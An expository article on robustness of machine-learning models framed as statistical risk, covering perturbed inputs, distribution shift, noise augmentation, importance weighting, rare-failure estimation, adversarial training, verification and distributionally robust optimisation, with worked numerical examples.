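# Robustness to perturbed inputs and shifted data as a problem of statistical risk

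## Risk, perturbed inputs and shifted data

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a model stays accurate when it is used under conditions that differ from those of its training. A photograph may contain noise or a small alteration chosen to fool the classifier. A film recommender may rely on a network of similarities between films that has changed since training. A hospital may buy a diagnostic model trained on another hospital's patients. A model that is highly accurate on familiar data can fail badly in any of these situations. Much of the theory treats such failures as a statistical problem in which training makes one average small, but the people who rely on the model need a different quantity to be small. Researchers still disagree about which quantity that should be, and the choice can determine whether the same model is judged nearly perfect or useless.

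### What a small average loss guarantees

A loss, written ℓ, is a number that measures how wrong one prediction is. The simplest loss for a classifier is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Let h be the model, x an input and y the correct answer, and suppose that pairs (x, y) come from some fixed probability distribution P. The clean risk of h, also called its standard or nominal risk, is its expected loss on unperturbed data from P:

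clean risk of h = E[ℓ(h(x), y)]

With the 0-or-1 loss this is just the error rate on fresh examples. Nobody can compute it, as the introductory text *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) points out, because nobody knows P. What a developer has is a sample of n pairs. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) puts the sample average in place of the expectation and chooses, from some class H of candidate models, the one that makes this average smallest:

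minimise (1/n) · [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)] over h in H

The motivation is the law of large numbers, by which the average loss over many independent examples is close to the expected loss for a model fixed in advance. Training complicates this because the developer chooses the model using the sample, and a search through many candidates may find one that fits the sample by chance.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, works through the simplest repair. Suppose H contains a finite number |H| of classifiers. For any single one, the chance that its error on the sample misses its true error by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Adding up that chance over all the candidates gives 2|H|·exp(−2nε²). It follows that, with probability at least 1−α, every candidate's sample error lies within

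√[(ln(2|H|) + ln(1/α)) / (2n)]

of its true error, including the candidate that training happens to pick. For a million classifiers, 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, this comes to about 0.031, or three percentage points. The number of candidates enters only through its logarithm, which is why the bound survives such a large search. It does not survive a modern neural network: Zhao notes that classical capacity bounds often become vacuous there, although the networks still predict well on new data.

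Holland and Tanabe (2023), in *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk*, give the general form of the guarantee. With high probability over the draw of the training sample, the chosen model's expected loss is within a small tolerance of the best achievable. This requires the training examples to be drawn independently from the same distribution as the test data. The guarantee also covers only the average loss. If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that calls everyone healthy has an error rate of 1% but misses every case. Holland and Tanabe list several things that a small average loss does not provide guarantees about, including rare but catastrophic events and the treatment of under-represented groups.

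A model's behaviour on small malicious alterations also has little effect on its average loss, because such alterations rarely occur in an ordinary sample. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, point to overwhelming evidence that classifiers trained by ERM are sensitive to imperceptible changes in their inputs. One can often find a tiny change to a correctly classified input that makes the model misclassify it. Researchers have observed this in both linear models and deep networks.

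### Changes to the input, the structure and the distribution

The simplest kind of change replaces an input x with x+δ. The perturbation set Δ contains the allowed changes δ, for example all those of size at most ε. Size may mean the Euclidean length of δ or the largest change to any single pixel. Zhao observes that neither perfectly models human perception, though each makes the assumption explicit. Sometimes the allowed changes depend on the input, as when the only edit allowed to a sentence is swapping a word for its synonym. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) covers such cases with a perturbation map, which assigns each x its own set of allowed versions.

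A perturbation set, Δ, does not specify how often each change occurs, so a perturbation distribution, r, assigns probabilities over Δ, often uniform ones. According to *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025), an analyst who fixes the wrong distribution in advance may underestimate the true risk. The paper proposes learning the distribution from data instead.

Other models compute on a structure as well as on an input. A graph neural network, for example, combines the value at each node of a graph with the values at linked nodes. Cerviño, Ruiz and Ribeiro (2021), in *Training Stable Graph Neural Networks Through Constrained Learning*, give the example of a social network, where friendships form, end, and grow stronger or weaker with the frequency of contact. In a wireless network, noise in the environment alters the channels between devices. *Learning Stochastic Graph Neural Networks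 with Constrained Variance* (2022) is also motivated by differences between the graph at training time and the graph at test time. If a matrix S holds the strength of every link, a perturbed structure is another matrix Ŝ whose distance from S is at most ε. The definitions for inputs then carry over, with the model's output on Ŝ replacing its output on x+δ. One practical difference is that a perturbed link stays perturbed for every input the model processes on that graph.

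Distribution shift is the broadest of these changes: a developer trains on P and somebody uses the model on a different distribution Q. Zhao writes the risk under Q as the risk under P plus a term for the price of the change. Collecting more data from P improves the estimate of the risk under P and may reveal nothing about the price. The standard names for shifts depend on which part of the joint distribution of x and y moves:

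| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the mix of inputs | the answer that goes with a given input | a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night |
| Label shift | how common each answer is | the inputs that go with a given answer | disease rates differ between hospitals, symptoms do not |
| Concept shift | the answer that goes with a given input | in the pure case, the mix of inputs | a revised treatment protocol changes patients' outcomes |

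The night-time example comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), and the two medical examples come from *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026). The healthcare paper also warns that real shifts may not fit a single row. The mix of patients and the meaning of their symptoms may change together, and a remedy designed for only one of these changes is then not enough.

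*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, classifies shifts by how the training and test domains differ. Each example belongs to a domain, such as the region that a satellite image shows. In domain generalisation, the test domains do not appear in the training data. In subpopulation shift, they do appear but in different proportions, and models are usually judged by their accuracy on the domain where they perform worst. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks, still occasionally make unacceptable errors under distribution shift.

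No method can handle every shift, as Zhao shows in a short proof. Suppose Q puts some weight on a region where P puts none. Two problems can then agree on all the training data but require opposite answers in that region, so any answer a learner gives there will be wrong for one of them. Any guarantee must therefore assume some link between P and Q. Work on perturbed inputs assumes a strong link by definition, namely that x+δ stays near x and keeps the same correct answer y. Concept shift breaks that assumption, which is one reason to doubt that robustness to perturbations automatically brings robustness to shifts.

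### Three risks and a worked example

With a perturbation set and a perturbation distribution in hand, Robey and colleagues put the three main risks in one notation:

| Risk | Formula | What happens to each input |
|---|---|---|
| Clean risk | E[ ℓ(h(x), y) ] | nothing |
| Average perturbed risk | E[ average over δ ∼ r of ℓ(h(x+δ), y) ] | a random change |
| Worst-case risk | E[ maximum over δ in Δ of ℓ(h(x+δ), y) ] | the most harmful allowed change |

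All three risks average over examples. "Worst-case" refers to the change, not the example, so a model can have a low worst-case risk and still do very badly on a few inputs. The worst-case risk, also called adversarial risk, is never below the average perturbed risk, and it is never below the clean risk if Δ includes leaving the input alone. The clean risk can be higher or lower than the average perturbed risk, because random noise sometimes pushes a misclassified input back to the correct side of the decision boundary.

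The average perturbed risk is also the clean risk on a different distribution, the one obtained by adding noise to every input. No single noisy distribution gives the worst-case risk for every model, because the most harmful change to an input depends on the model.

A linear classifier for small images illustrates how far apart these risks can be. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 3,072 inputs. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and decides by the sign of the total. Suppose the weight vector w has length 1 and some correctly classified image has a score of 0.5, so that its margin (its distance from the decision boundary) is 0.5. Suppose also that any change δ of length at most 1 is allowed.

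Suppose first that δ has length 1 and points in a random direction. It moves the score by w·δ, the component of δ along w. The squares of the 3,072 components of δ add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same expected value, 1/3,072. So the component along w is typically about 1/√3,072, or 0.018, in size, and it is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. To cause an error it would have to reach −0.5, nearly 28 times its typical size, and the probability of that is far below one in 10¹⁰⁰.

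An adversary can choose δ = −w instead of a random perturbation. This choice also has length 1, but it lowers the score from 0.5 to −0.5. On this image, the classifier therefore has a clean error of 0, an average perturbed error of nearly 0 and a worst-case error of 1.

The harmful change can also be inconspicuous. If all the weights are equally large, each is 0.018 in size, and shifting every colour value by 0.01 in the harmful direction (on a scale from 0 to 1) lowers the score by 3,072 × 0.018 × 0.01, or about 0.55, which is enough to do harm. According to Zhao, high dimension helps an attacker because thousands of changes, each too small to notice, all push the score in the same direction, whereas random changes mostly cancel.

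The effect extends beyond this example. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found that a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs was at least 15 times more robust to random noise than to adversarial noise. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that for linear classifiers with d inputs, the shortest harmful change in a random direction is, up to constants, √d times as long as the shortest in any direction. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only slightly.

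The paper tests whether real networks behave this way by letting an adversary search only inside a randomly chosen subspace with m of the d dimensions, where the theory predicts a factor of √(d/m). On three image datasets and networks of the time, the average measured factor was within 10% of the prediction, for subspaces as small as a hundredth of the full dimension. The measurements do not cover a single random direction, for which the theorem's constants are looser and the paper's illustration is one photograph of a cauliflower. Still, the pattern is strong enough to establish that low error under random noise is very weak evidence about worst-case error. The example does not show which of the two errors a user should care about, because that depends on whether the harmful direction will ever occur.

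### The robustness gap and the accuracy-robustness trade-off

People often use "cost" for two different comparisons, and several later disputes depend on the distinction. The robustness gap is a single model's perturbed loss minus its clean loss. The accuracy-robustness trade-off is the clean accuracy that a user gives up by choosing the more robust of two models. The robustness gap depends on which perturbed risk is used. In the example with 3,072 inputs, it is close to 0 for random changes and 1 for the worst change.

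A small gap between clean and perturbed error does not prove that a model is good. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that always gives the same label is wrong 90% of the time on both clean and perturbed inputs, so its gap is zero. A model with 5% clean error and 40% perturbed error has a gap of 35 points, but it makes fewer errors on both kinds of input.

Cerviño and colleagues report an experiment in which both quantities are visible. They trained one-layer graph neural networks to predict film ratings from 1 to 5, once in the ordinary way and once with a cap on the gap, and then disturbed the graph of similarities between films. The errors below are root mean squared errors in rating points, at the largest disturbance they tried:

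| Training | Clean error | Perturbed error | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.863 | 1.018 | 0.155 |
| With a cap on the gap | 0.870 | 0.939 | 0.069 |

The cap cut the gap by more than half. The trade-off is the difference between the two clean errors, 0.007, which is far smaller than the reported spread of about 0.1 over ten random splits of the data, so no trade-off was detectable in this case. Other models and other kinds of perturbation may well behave differently. Even a theorem showing that robust models must lose clean accuracy would not determine how large a particular model's gap has to be.

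### Which risk to minimise

There are four main approaches. The first minimises the average perturbed risk by training on randomly changed inputs or deliberately varied data. The second minimises the worst case, either over the changes to each input or, in distributionally robust optimisation, over a set of distributions near the training distribution. Robey and colleagues propose guarding against most perturbations, so that the model is right on at least a share 1−ρ of the changes to an input, for a small tolerance ρ that the user picks. Cerviño and colleagues minimise clean risk under the constraint that the perturbed loss may exceed the clean loss by no more than a set amount.

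## Minimising the average loss over perturbed and varied data

Of the four approaches, minimising the average perturbed risk is closest to ordinary training. The case for it is that disturbances, such as noise from a car's imperfect camera sensor or a hospital's scanner, are usually not chosen to do the most damage. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) argues that users in such cases need the probability of a harmful input to be low enough, and that zero is typically neither feasible nor necessary. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train a network that never errs, or to prove that one of the necessary size never errs, but the manufacturer still has to decide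 whether the car is safe to deploy.

When the aim is a low average loss, worst-case risk can rank two models in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues imagine a diagnostic network that withstands every allowed change on 80% of scans but often misreads the other 20% when random noise is added. If "often" means half the time, it misreads 10% of noisy scans overall. A second network that is right under 95% of random changes misreads only 5%, yet it may have the higher worst-case risk, because a scan counts as a failure if even one allowed change causes an error.

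Minimising an average loss also takes little extra computation. Adversarial training searches for a harmful change at every step, which made it about six times slower in Wang and colleagues' tests. Training on small random noise added no appreciable time and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Noise augmentation and its smoothing effect

Noise augmentation means adding a random change δ to each training input and keeping the label. The developer then minimises

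(1/n) · [ℓ(h(x₁+δ₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ+δₙ), yₙ)]

and draws new changes on each pass through the data. This is ERM on the distribution of noisy inputs, so the guarantee for a finite class of models carries over to the error on one noisy copy of the sample.

Wang and colleagues found that one random change per input is often enough to estimate the average loss over a large data set, because the errors in the individual estimates are independent and largely cancel. A few fragile inputs also contribute most of the total loss, so large relative errors in the estimates for robust inputs hardly matter.

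The developer still has to choose the perturbation distribution. Wang and colleagues advise choosing one that covers any change that matters, instead of trying to model exactly the noise the network will meet in use. On handwritten digits, a network trained on heavy-tailed Cauchy noise also did reasonably well under uniform noise. Training on larger noise helped against larger noise, with some loss of accuracy on clean images.

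A short calculation gives the effect of small noise on training. Fix one example, and let g(x) = ℓ(h(x), y) be its loss as a function of the input. Suppose that the loss is smooth and that the components of δ are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance σ². To second order,

g(x+δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where ∇g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of g. Now average over δ. The middle term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. In the last term, products of two different components average to zero and each square averages to σ², so only the diagonal of H survives:

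average of g(x+δ) ≈ g(x) + (σ²/2) · trace(H)

The trace is the sum of the loss's curvatures along all the input directions. For a model with one output and the loss ½(h(x)−y)², it equals

Σ (∂h/∂xᵢ)² + (h(x)−y) · Σ ∂²h/∂xᵢ²

The first sum is never negative, but the second part can be, which makes the whole expression awkward to use as a penalty. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) showed that the second part vanishes at the minimum. With plenty of data and a flexible enough model, the best h(x) is close to the average of y at that x, so the errors h(x)−y average to nearly zero there, even if individual errors are large. This leaves the clean risk plus (σ²/2) times the expected sum of squared slopes of h.

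Penalties of this kind, which discourage a function from changing quickly, are called Tikhonov regularisation. Bishop also derived a similar penalty for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, in which each squared slope is weighted by a factor that depends on the predicted probability. In general, Bishop's result holds only for small noise, but for a linear model h(x) = w·x with squared loss it is exact at any noise level, and the penalty is σ²/2 times the squared length of w.

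The linear case also shows why training on noise does little to flatten steep but rare directions. Suppose the model again has 3,072 inputs and a weight vector w of length 1, and that it predicts an example perfectly. Noise with a typical total length of 1 has σ² = 1/3,072 and adds 0.00016 to the expected loss. A change of length 1 along w adds 0.5, which is 3,072 times as much. If flattening this direction would raise the clean loss by more than 0.00016, training on noise will leave it steep.

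Fawzi and colleagues measured the same effect as a factor of √d in distance, which squared loss turns into d. Stronger noise would not help much. The noise on every colour value would need a standard deviation of 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the average to give the steep direction as much weight as an adversary would, and that would leave little of the picture. Nonlinear models can also have this weakness. One of Wang and colleagues' noise-trained image networks was 92% accurate under random noise and 0.2% accurate under changes found by search within the same limits.

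### Importance weighting for a known shift

Averages can also deal with some shifts in the data. A developer who cannot collect more varied data, for instance by pretraining on a broad mixture of sources, may still know how the population will change. Let p be the density of inputs in training and q the density in use. Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by w(x) = q(x)/p(x), a method that *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits to Shimodaira's work of 2000. Under covariate shift, where the answer that goes with each input stays the same, the weighted average is right in expectation, because the p in the denominator cancels the frequency with which each x turns up:

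E over p of [w(x) · loss] = E over q of [loss]

Suppose younger patients make up 90% of the training records and older patients 10%, but the model will serve a clinic where the split is 50/50. The weights are 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for a younger patient and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for an older one. If the model errs on 2% of younger and 20% of older patients, its error rate is 3.8% on the training mix and 11% at the clinic. The weighted average over the training mix equals the clinic's error rate: 0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 20% = 11%.

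Weighting the training records increases the variance of the estimate. With 1,000 records from the clinic itself, the estimate of 11% would have a standard error of 1.0 percentage points. With 1,000 weighted training records, the standard error is 2.2 points, so the developer needs about five times as many records for the same precision. Most of the estimate depends on about 100 older patients, and each error among them counts five times.

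Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that the variance of the weights is E[w²]−1, which is 1.78 here, and that E[w²] also governs how fast weighted learning converges. A common summary is the effective sample size, n/E[w²], which is 360 out of 1,000. Precision falls further than this in the example because the errors are concentrated in the group with the large weight. If only 1% of the training records came from older patients, their weight would be 50 and the effective sample size about 40.

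The problem can be much worse with continuous data. Cortes and colleagues consider inputs from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in training and 10 in use. A few extreme training points then receive such large weights that they determine which model is chosen. In a two-dimensional experiment where the training data had 0.3 times the spread of the target data, the weighted classifier's error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 examples. At 0.75 times the spread, the classifier learned successfully and fairly quickly. In theory, the boundary is about 0.71, below which E[w²] is infinite. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) lists clipping the largest weights among the usual remedies. Clipping reduces the variance but brings back some bias, and Cortes and colleagues caution that it does not always improve performance.

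Deep networks raise a separate difficulty, which is that the weights can lose their effect as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights on the two classes that ranged from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights changed the predictions early on, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to how many test images the network labelled as dogs. A network that can fit every training example does not have to accept errors on one group to reduce errors on another, so changing the groups' weights has little effect.

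The effect of importance weights also depends on the form of the loss. Cross-entropy falls roughly as e^(−m) when an example's margin m grows, so multiplying it by 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by 5.5, a fixed amount that becomes negligible as training increases the margins. This fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that a penalty on large network weights, which holds the margins down, restored part of the effect. It also fits the reply in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), which proves for linear classifiers that importance weights keep their influence if the loss falls as a power of the margin instead of exponentially. The same paper found that such losses helped neural networks under distribution shift. Importance weighting is therefore still usable with deep networks, but a developer cannot assume that a weighted loss has had any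 effect.

### Estimating how often a model fails

A user has to know how large the remaining risk is to decide whether it is acceptable. For a single input, Webb and colleagues measure it as the probability that a random change makes the model fail. Plain sampling draws n changes and reports the fraction that cause a failure. If the true probability is p, the relative error is about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% takes roughly 100/p samples. For a one-in-a-million failure, that is 100 million samples. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same sampling rule for engineering simulations. With far fewer samples, the estimate will almost always be zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a user cannot tell from a zero whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

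Splitting methods break one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. They need a score s that shows how close the model is to failing and reaches 0 when it does. For a classifier, s can be the highest output for any other label minus the output for the original label. Webb and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. Draw N random changes and compute s for each.
2. Set a level that the top 10% of the scores reach, and discard the other changes.
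3. Copy the survivors until there are N again. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take its score below the level, so that the copies spread out over the region above it.
4. Repeat with a higher level each time until the level reaches 0, and multiply together the fractions that survived.

Suppose six rounds each keep 10% of the changes, and 40% of the changes in the last round cause a failure. The estimated probability of failure is then 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or 4 in 10 million. Plain sampling would need 250 million draws to get within 10% of that.

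Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 safety properties. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about 3 seconds per property. Plain sampling took about 3 minutes and 10 billion draws per property, and missed 8 of the rarest violations. The two methods' estimates agreed where failures were common enough for both to work. They also agreed on an image network with about two million parameters.

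The estimates are biased if the copies in step 3 have not spread out properly, and images with more pixels needed more steps. If the true probability is zero, the level would never reach 0, so the algorithm stops once its estimate falls below a preset threshold. A reported zero therefore means only that the estimate fell below that threshold. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, test whether the failure probability is below a critical threshold, with guarantees that hold for finite samples.

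Researchers have since applied these methods to language models, where very rare failures can matter because of heavy use. A failure with probability 10⁻⁷ per query should occur about 100 times in a billion queries. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies splitting to outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal activations to judge which unfinished responses are likely to end in the failure, and devote more of the sampling to those.

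A measure for the whole network is easier to estimate. Wang and colleagues average the failure probability over both inputs and changes, and count any wrong label as a failure, so their measure is the average perturbed risk with the 0-or-1 loss. One random change per test input is usually enough, because inputs that fail often account for most of the average. If 1% of inputs fail half the time and the rest fail once in a million, the average is 0.5%, and the second group adds only 0.0001 percentage points. The network-wide figure is therefore nearly useless for judging how safe the safest inputs are.

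Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a measure that treats the network as a black box. They add Gaussian noise to each numeric feature, with a standard deviation of σ times that feature's standard deviation, and compute the mean squared error over the whole data set. For classifiers they use the Brier score, the equivalent for predicted probabilities. They repeat this with new draws of the noise, and the measure θ is the smallest value that the error does not exceed in at least 95% of draws. Because each error is an average over the data set, θ should be close to the average perturbed risk when the data set is large.

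They raised σ from 0 to 1 on five data sets and fitted an S-shaped curve to the ratio of θ to the clean error. They then ranked the data sets by an index of how low each curve lies relative to the others, after rescaling every curve to the same height. The results below are for noise on all the numeric features:

| Data set | Noise level σ at which θ is twice the clean error | Robustness index (higher is better) |
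|---|---|---|
| Deaths from cancer | 0.055 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.073 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer | 0.303 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease | not reached by σ = 1 | 0.28 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.153 | 0.17 |

The ranking is hard to accept. Levene and Harris call the cancer-deaths model the most robust, but its error bound doubles at the smallest noise level of the five. Its fitted curve levels off at about 242 times the clean error, compared with 2.2 times for heart disease, and the rescaling removes this difference. The two top-ranked data sets also have only 31 rows each, and the networks were tested on their training data.

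The doubling point is more informative, although it favours models that are inaccurate on clean data. Even after doubling, the digit network's error bound is only about a quarter of the heart-disease network's clean error. A user choosing between models for the same task would do better to compare θ at the noise level expected in use.

The main objection to all these averages is that a deliberate search can find harmful changes that random sampling would almost never draw. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method.

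## Minimising the worst case over inputs and over distributions

Deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail matters whenever somebody gains from the failure, and people have built such attacks outside digital images too. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) lists stickers that mislead stop-sign recognition, eyeglasses designed to evade face recognition, voice commands that humans cannot hear, and jailbreaks of large language models.

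A low probability of failure under random changes gives little protection even against an attacker who can only guess. If one random change in a million makes the model fail on some input, an attacker who tries a million independent changes has a 63% chance of finding a failure. By contrast, a worst-case risk of 3% means that at most 3% of inputs have any allowed change that causes an error, however the attacker looks for it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) argues for this risk because a small value rules out every allowed attack, whereas withstanding the attacks known today doesn't show that a model will withstand new ones.

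The same problem arises without an opponent when the future distribution is unknown. Importance weighting requires the ratio of future to present densities, which a developer cannot estimate when selling a diagnostic model to hospitals that have not yet opened. The developer can still choose a set of plausible distributions and bound the expected loss over all of them. If the largest expected loss in the set is 5%, the model's expected loss is at most 5% under every distribution in the set. This bound does not require knowing how likely each distribution is.

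*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey for *Acta Numerica*, also discusses a psychological motivation for worst-case rules. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mixture, even when the odds for the unknown urn are at least as good. This may explain why worst-case rules appeal to people, but it is a weak reason to adopt one. A better reason is that a worst-case bound does not depend on unknown probabilities. The bound holds only for the inputs or distributions in the chosen set, so most of the difficulty lies in choosing that set.

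### Adversarial training

For perturbed inputs, the developer wants the model that solves

minimise over h: E[ maximum over δ in Δ of ℓ(h(x+δ), y) ]

This is a min-max problem. The inner maximisation attacks a fixed model, and the outer minimisation trains a model against those attacks. Adversarial training alternates between the two. Suppose Δ allows each pixel to change by at most ε. One round then works as follows:

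1. Take a batch of training examples and start each input x at a random point within the allowed range.
2. Hold the model fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Its sign at each pixel tells whether raising or lowering that pixel increases the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small step η in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set. Here that means resetting any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value.
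5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights at the perturbed inputs, and update the weights to lower that loss.

For example, suppose a pixel has the value 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and η = 0.02. If the search starts there and the gradient is positive at each step, the pixel moves to 0.52 and then to 0.54, which the projection cuts back to 0.53. This search is projected gradient ascent, which the literature usually calls projected gradient descent (PGD) on the negative loss. With ten search steps, each weight update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

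A version that needs less computation takes a single step of size ε. One step is enough for a linear classifier, because the signs of the gradient are the same at every point and the most harmful change moves every pixel by the full ε. In a neural network the signs can differ between points, so a single step may produce a perturbation that does little harm.

Step 6 holds the perturbed inputs fixed while updating the weights, although the worst inputs depend on the weights. This is valid if the search has found the true maximum. A tiny adjustment of δ then cannot raise the loss to first order, so a small change in the weights affects the maximum, to first order, only through its direct effect on the loss at that δ. If the search stopped short of the maximum, the update lowers the loss at the point it found but may leave the loss high at the true worst point.

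A network's loss has many separate peaks as a function of its input, so finding the maximum looks intractable in theory. To see how much this matters in practice, Mądry and colleagues took five images each from a set of handwritten digits and a set of small colour photographs, and ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each image. The searches ended at peaks that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find inputs with much higher loss, and compared this limit on the attacker to the limits on computing power that cryptographers assume.

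The comparison is a reasonable working assumption but not a proof. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that an isolated peak with a much larger loss could exist, and 100,000 gradient searches from random points could easily miss a narrow one.

### Attacks give lower bounds and verification gives upper bounds

A search tries only allowed changes, so the largest loss it finds cannot exceed the true maximum. An attack therefore gives a lower bound on worst-case risk, and adversarial training minimises that lower bound, whereas a guarantee needs an upper bound. Training can reduce the lower bound by making the model robust or by making the search fail. If training flattens the loss close to each input but leaves it steep a little further away, the gradient gives the search no useful direction, and someone could still find the harmful change by other means.

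A verification method calculates a range that must contain the model's output for every allowed change to an input, whereas a search tries changes one at a time. If even the least favourable value in that range gives the right label, no attack within the allowed set can succeed. Searching therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case error, and verification gives an upper bound. Suppose a search fools a classifier on 300 of 1,000 test images, and a verifier proves that it is safe on 550 others. The worst-case error on those 1,000 images is then between 30% and 45%, because neither method settles the remaining 150.

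A small network illustrates how a verifier works and why its bound can be too pessimistic. The input x may lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Two hidden units compute max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), and the network subtracts both from 1.5 to get its score. A negative score would be an error. The simplest verifier tracks the range of each unit separately. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the score is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and the verifier cannot rule out an error. But both units depend on the same x, so at least one of them is always 0. The true minimum is therefore 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the network is safe.

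Splitting the problem into cases tightens the bound. For x below 0 the first unit is 0, for x above 0 the second is 0, and in both cases the lowest possible score is 0.5. But with k units that may be on or off, an exact check can require up to 2ᵏ cases, which is more than a billion for 30 units. Verifiers for larger networks therefore have to use somewhat loose bounds. A developer can also train on the verified upper bound itself, which gives a guarantee for each training image but penalises the model for some errors that could never occur. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, avoids tracking ranges through the network and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

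### Distributions near the training data

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) applies the min-max idea to whole distributions. Let U be a set of distributions that the developer wants to guard against, which the literature calls an ambiguity set. DRO solves

minimise over h: maximum over Q in U of E[ℓ(h(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from Q

DRO is ordinary risk minimisation when U contains only the training distribution. If U contains every possible distribution, an adversary can put all the probability on the worst example, and the result is usually too pessimistic to be useful. Kuhn and colleagues describe DRO as a blend of these two traditions, the first of which assumes a known distribution and the second only a range of possible outcomes.

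Early work defined U through moments. In a 1958 study that Kuhn and colleagues credit with pioneering the approach, Herbert Scarf asked how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. But very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so U still contains implausible distributions even after a developer has collected a lot of data. More recent work usually defines U as a neighbourhood of the training distribution, with a radius that the developer can shrink. The definition of "near" determines whether the adversary can change how often existing examples occur (reweighting neighbourhoods) or move examples to new places (transport neighbourhoods).

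### Reweighting and conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level β is the average of the worst fraction β of losses. Its variational formula, which expresses it as the solution of a minimisation problem, is

CVaR = minimum over τ of { τ + (1/β) · E[max(ℓ − τ, 0)] }

The number τ acts as a threshold, and the expectation counts only the amount by which losses exceed it. Take ten examples with equal weight, of which eight have a loss of 0.1, one has a loss of 1.0 and one has a loss of 3.0. The mean is 0.48 and the maximum is 3.0. For the worst fifth, β = 0.2 and 1/β = 5:

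| Threshold τ | Mean excess over τ | τ + 5 × mean excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 2.0 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The minimum is 2.0, the average of the two largest losses, 1.0 and 3.0. The formula is useful in training because it avoids sorting the losses. A developer can treat τ as one more parameter and minimise over it and the model's weights together. CVaR approaches the mean loss as β approaches 1 and the largest loss as β approaches 0.

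The same 2.0 is the answer to a DRO problem. Let an adversary reweight the ten examples, with the restriction that no example's weight may exceed five times its original value of 0.1. The most harmful choice is to give weight 0.5 to the loss of 3.0 and weight 0.5 to the loss of 1.0, for a mean of 2.0. To see that the match is no accident, let q₁, …, q₁₀ be any permitted weights. They add up to 1, so for every τ

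Σ qᵢℓᵢ = τ + Σ qᵢ(ℓᵢ − τ) ≤ τ + 0.5 · Σ max(ℓᵢ − τ, 0)

The right-hand side equals the expression in the table, because 0.5 times a sum over ten examples is 5 times their mean. Every threshold therefore gives an upper bound on what any adversary can achieve, and the adversary can reach the bound given by the best threshold.

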